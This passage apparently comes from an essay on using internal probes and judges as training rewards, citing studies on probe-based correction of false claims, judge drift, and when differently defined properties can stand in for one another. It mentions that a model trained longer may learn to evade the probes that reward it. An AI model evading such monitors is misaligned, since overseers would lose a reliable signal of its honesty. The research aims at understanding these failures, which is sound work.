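Training on a readout doesn't always fail this way. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Gemma-3-12B to retract or correct its false claims. The probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model. The full system, which also flags doubtful claims and picks the best of 32 attempted corrections, cut the rate of false claims by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, and 13 from the corrections themselves.

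Prasad and colleagues then used the reward probes to choose among corrections, and compared probes that read the trained model with probes that read the original. The success rates were almost the same, so training had apparently not broken the probes' ranking. The comparison used a single training run of 360 steps, and the system that graded the results was largely the same one that had labelled the probes' training data. Prasad and colleagues think it plausible that the model would learn to evade the probes with more training. Chen and Pan's experiment doesn't show how soon that would happen, because it used a different model, task and reward.

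One partial remedy is to keep checking C itself on the cases that selection produces. Chen and Pan locked the judge after a short warm-up and had the external panel score one image in 16, mostly images on which the judge had drifted. This gave better results on both benchmarks than having an external judge score every image. When they instead updated the judge using its own labels, its agreement with the panel recovered only briefly, with peaks that fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

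A readout can also fail as a reward if it varies too little. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses a probe to reward a model for writing useful training tasks. Even if the probe classifies held-out tasks accurately, it gives almost no signal when it assigns nearly the same reward to everything the model currently writes. The researchers therefore also measured how much the reward varied across the tasks the model was writing.

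### When the definition makes no difference

Sometimes a difference in definition has no practical consequences. Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures are defined differently, but each determines the other in every possible case, and anything that changes one changes the other. After conversion, either can replace the other for sorting, intervention and selection, and an explanation in one unit can be restated in the other.

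The same is nearly true of "three-sided" and "three-angled" for closed figures with straight sides. No bending or searching can produce such a figure with only one of the two properties. The difference matters only when explaining a component that could also receive open figures, like the angle detector in Sober's machine.

In general, F can replace C for a given use, even if their definitions differ, as long as they agree in every situation that the use involves. For prediction, these situations are the inputs that will occur. For selection and training, they include the inputs that the process will find or create. For intervention and explanation, F and C must also respond alike to each relevant change and have the same effects. If all these conditions hold, we don't need to settle whether F and C are really the same property.
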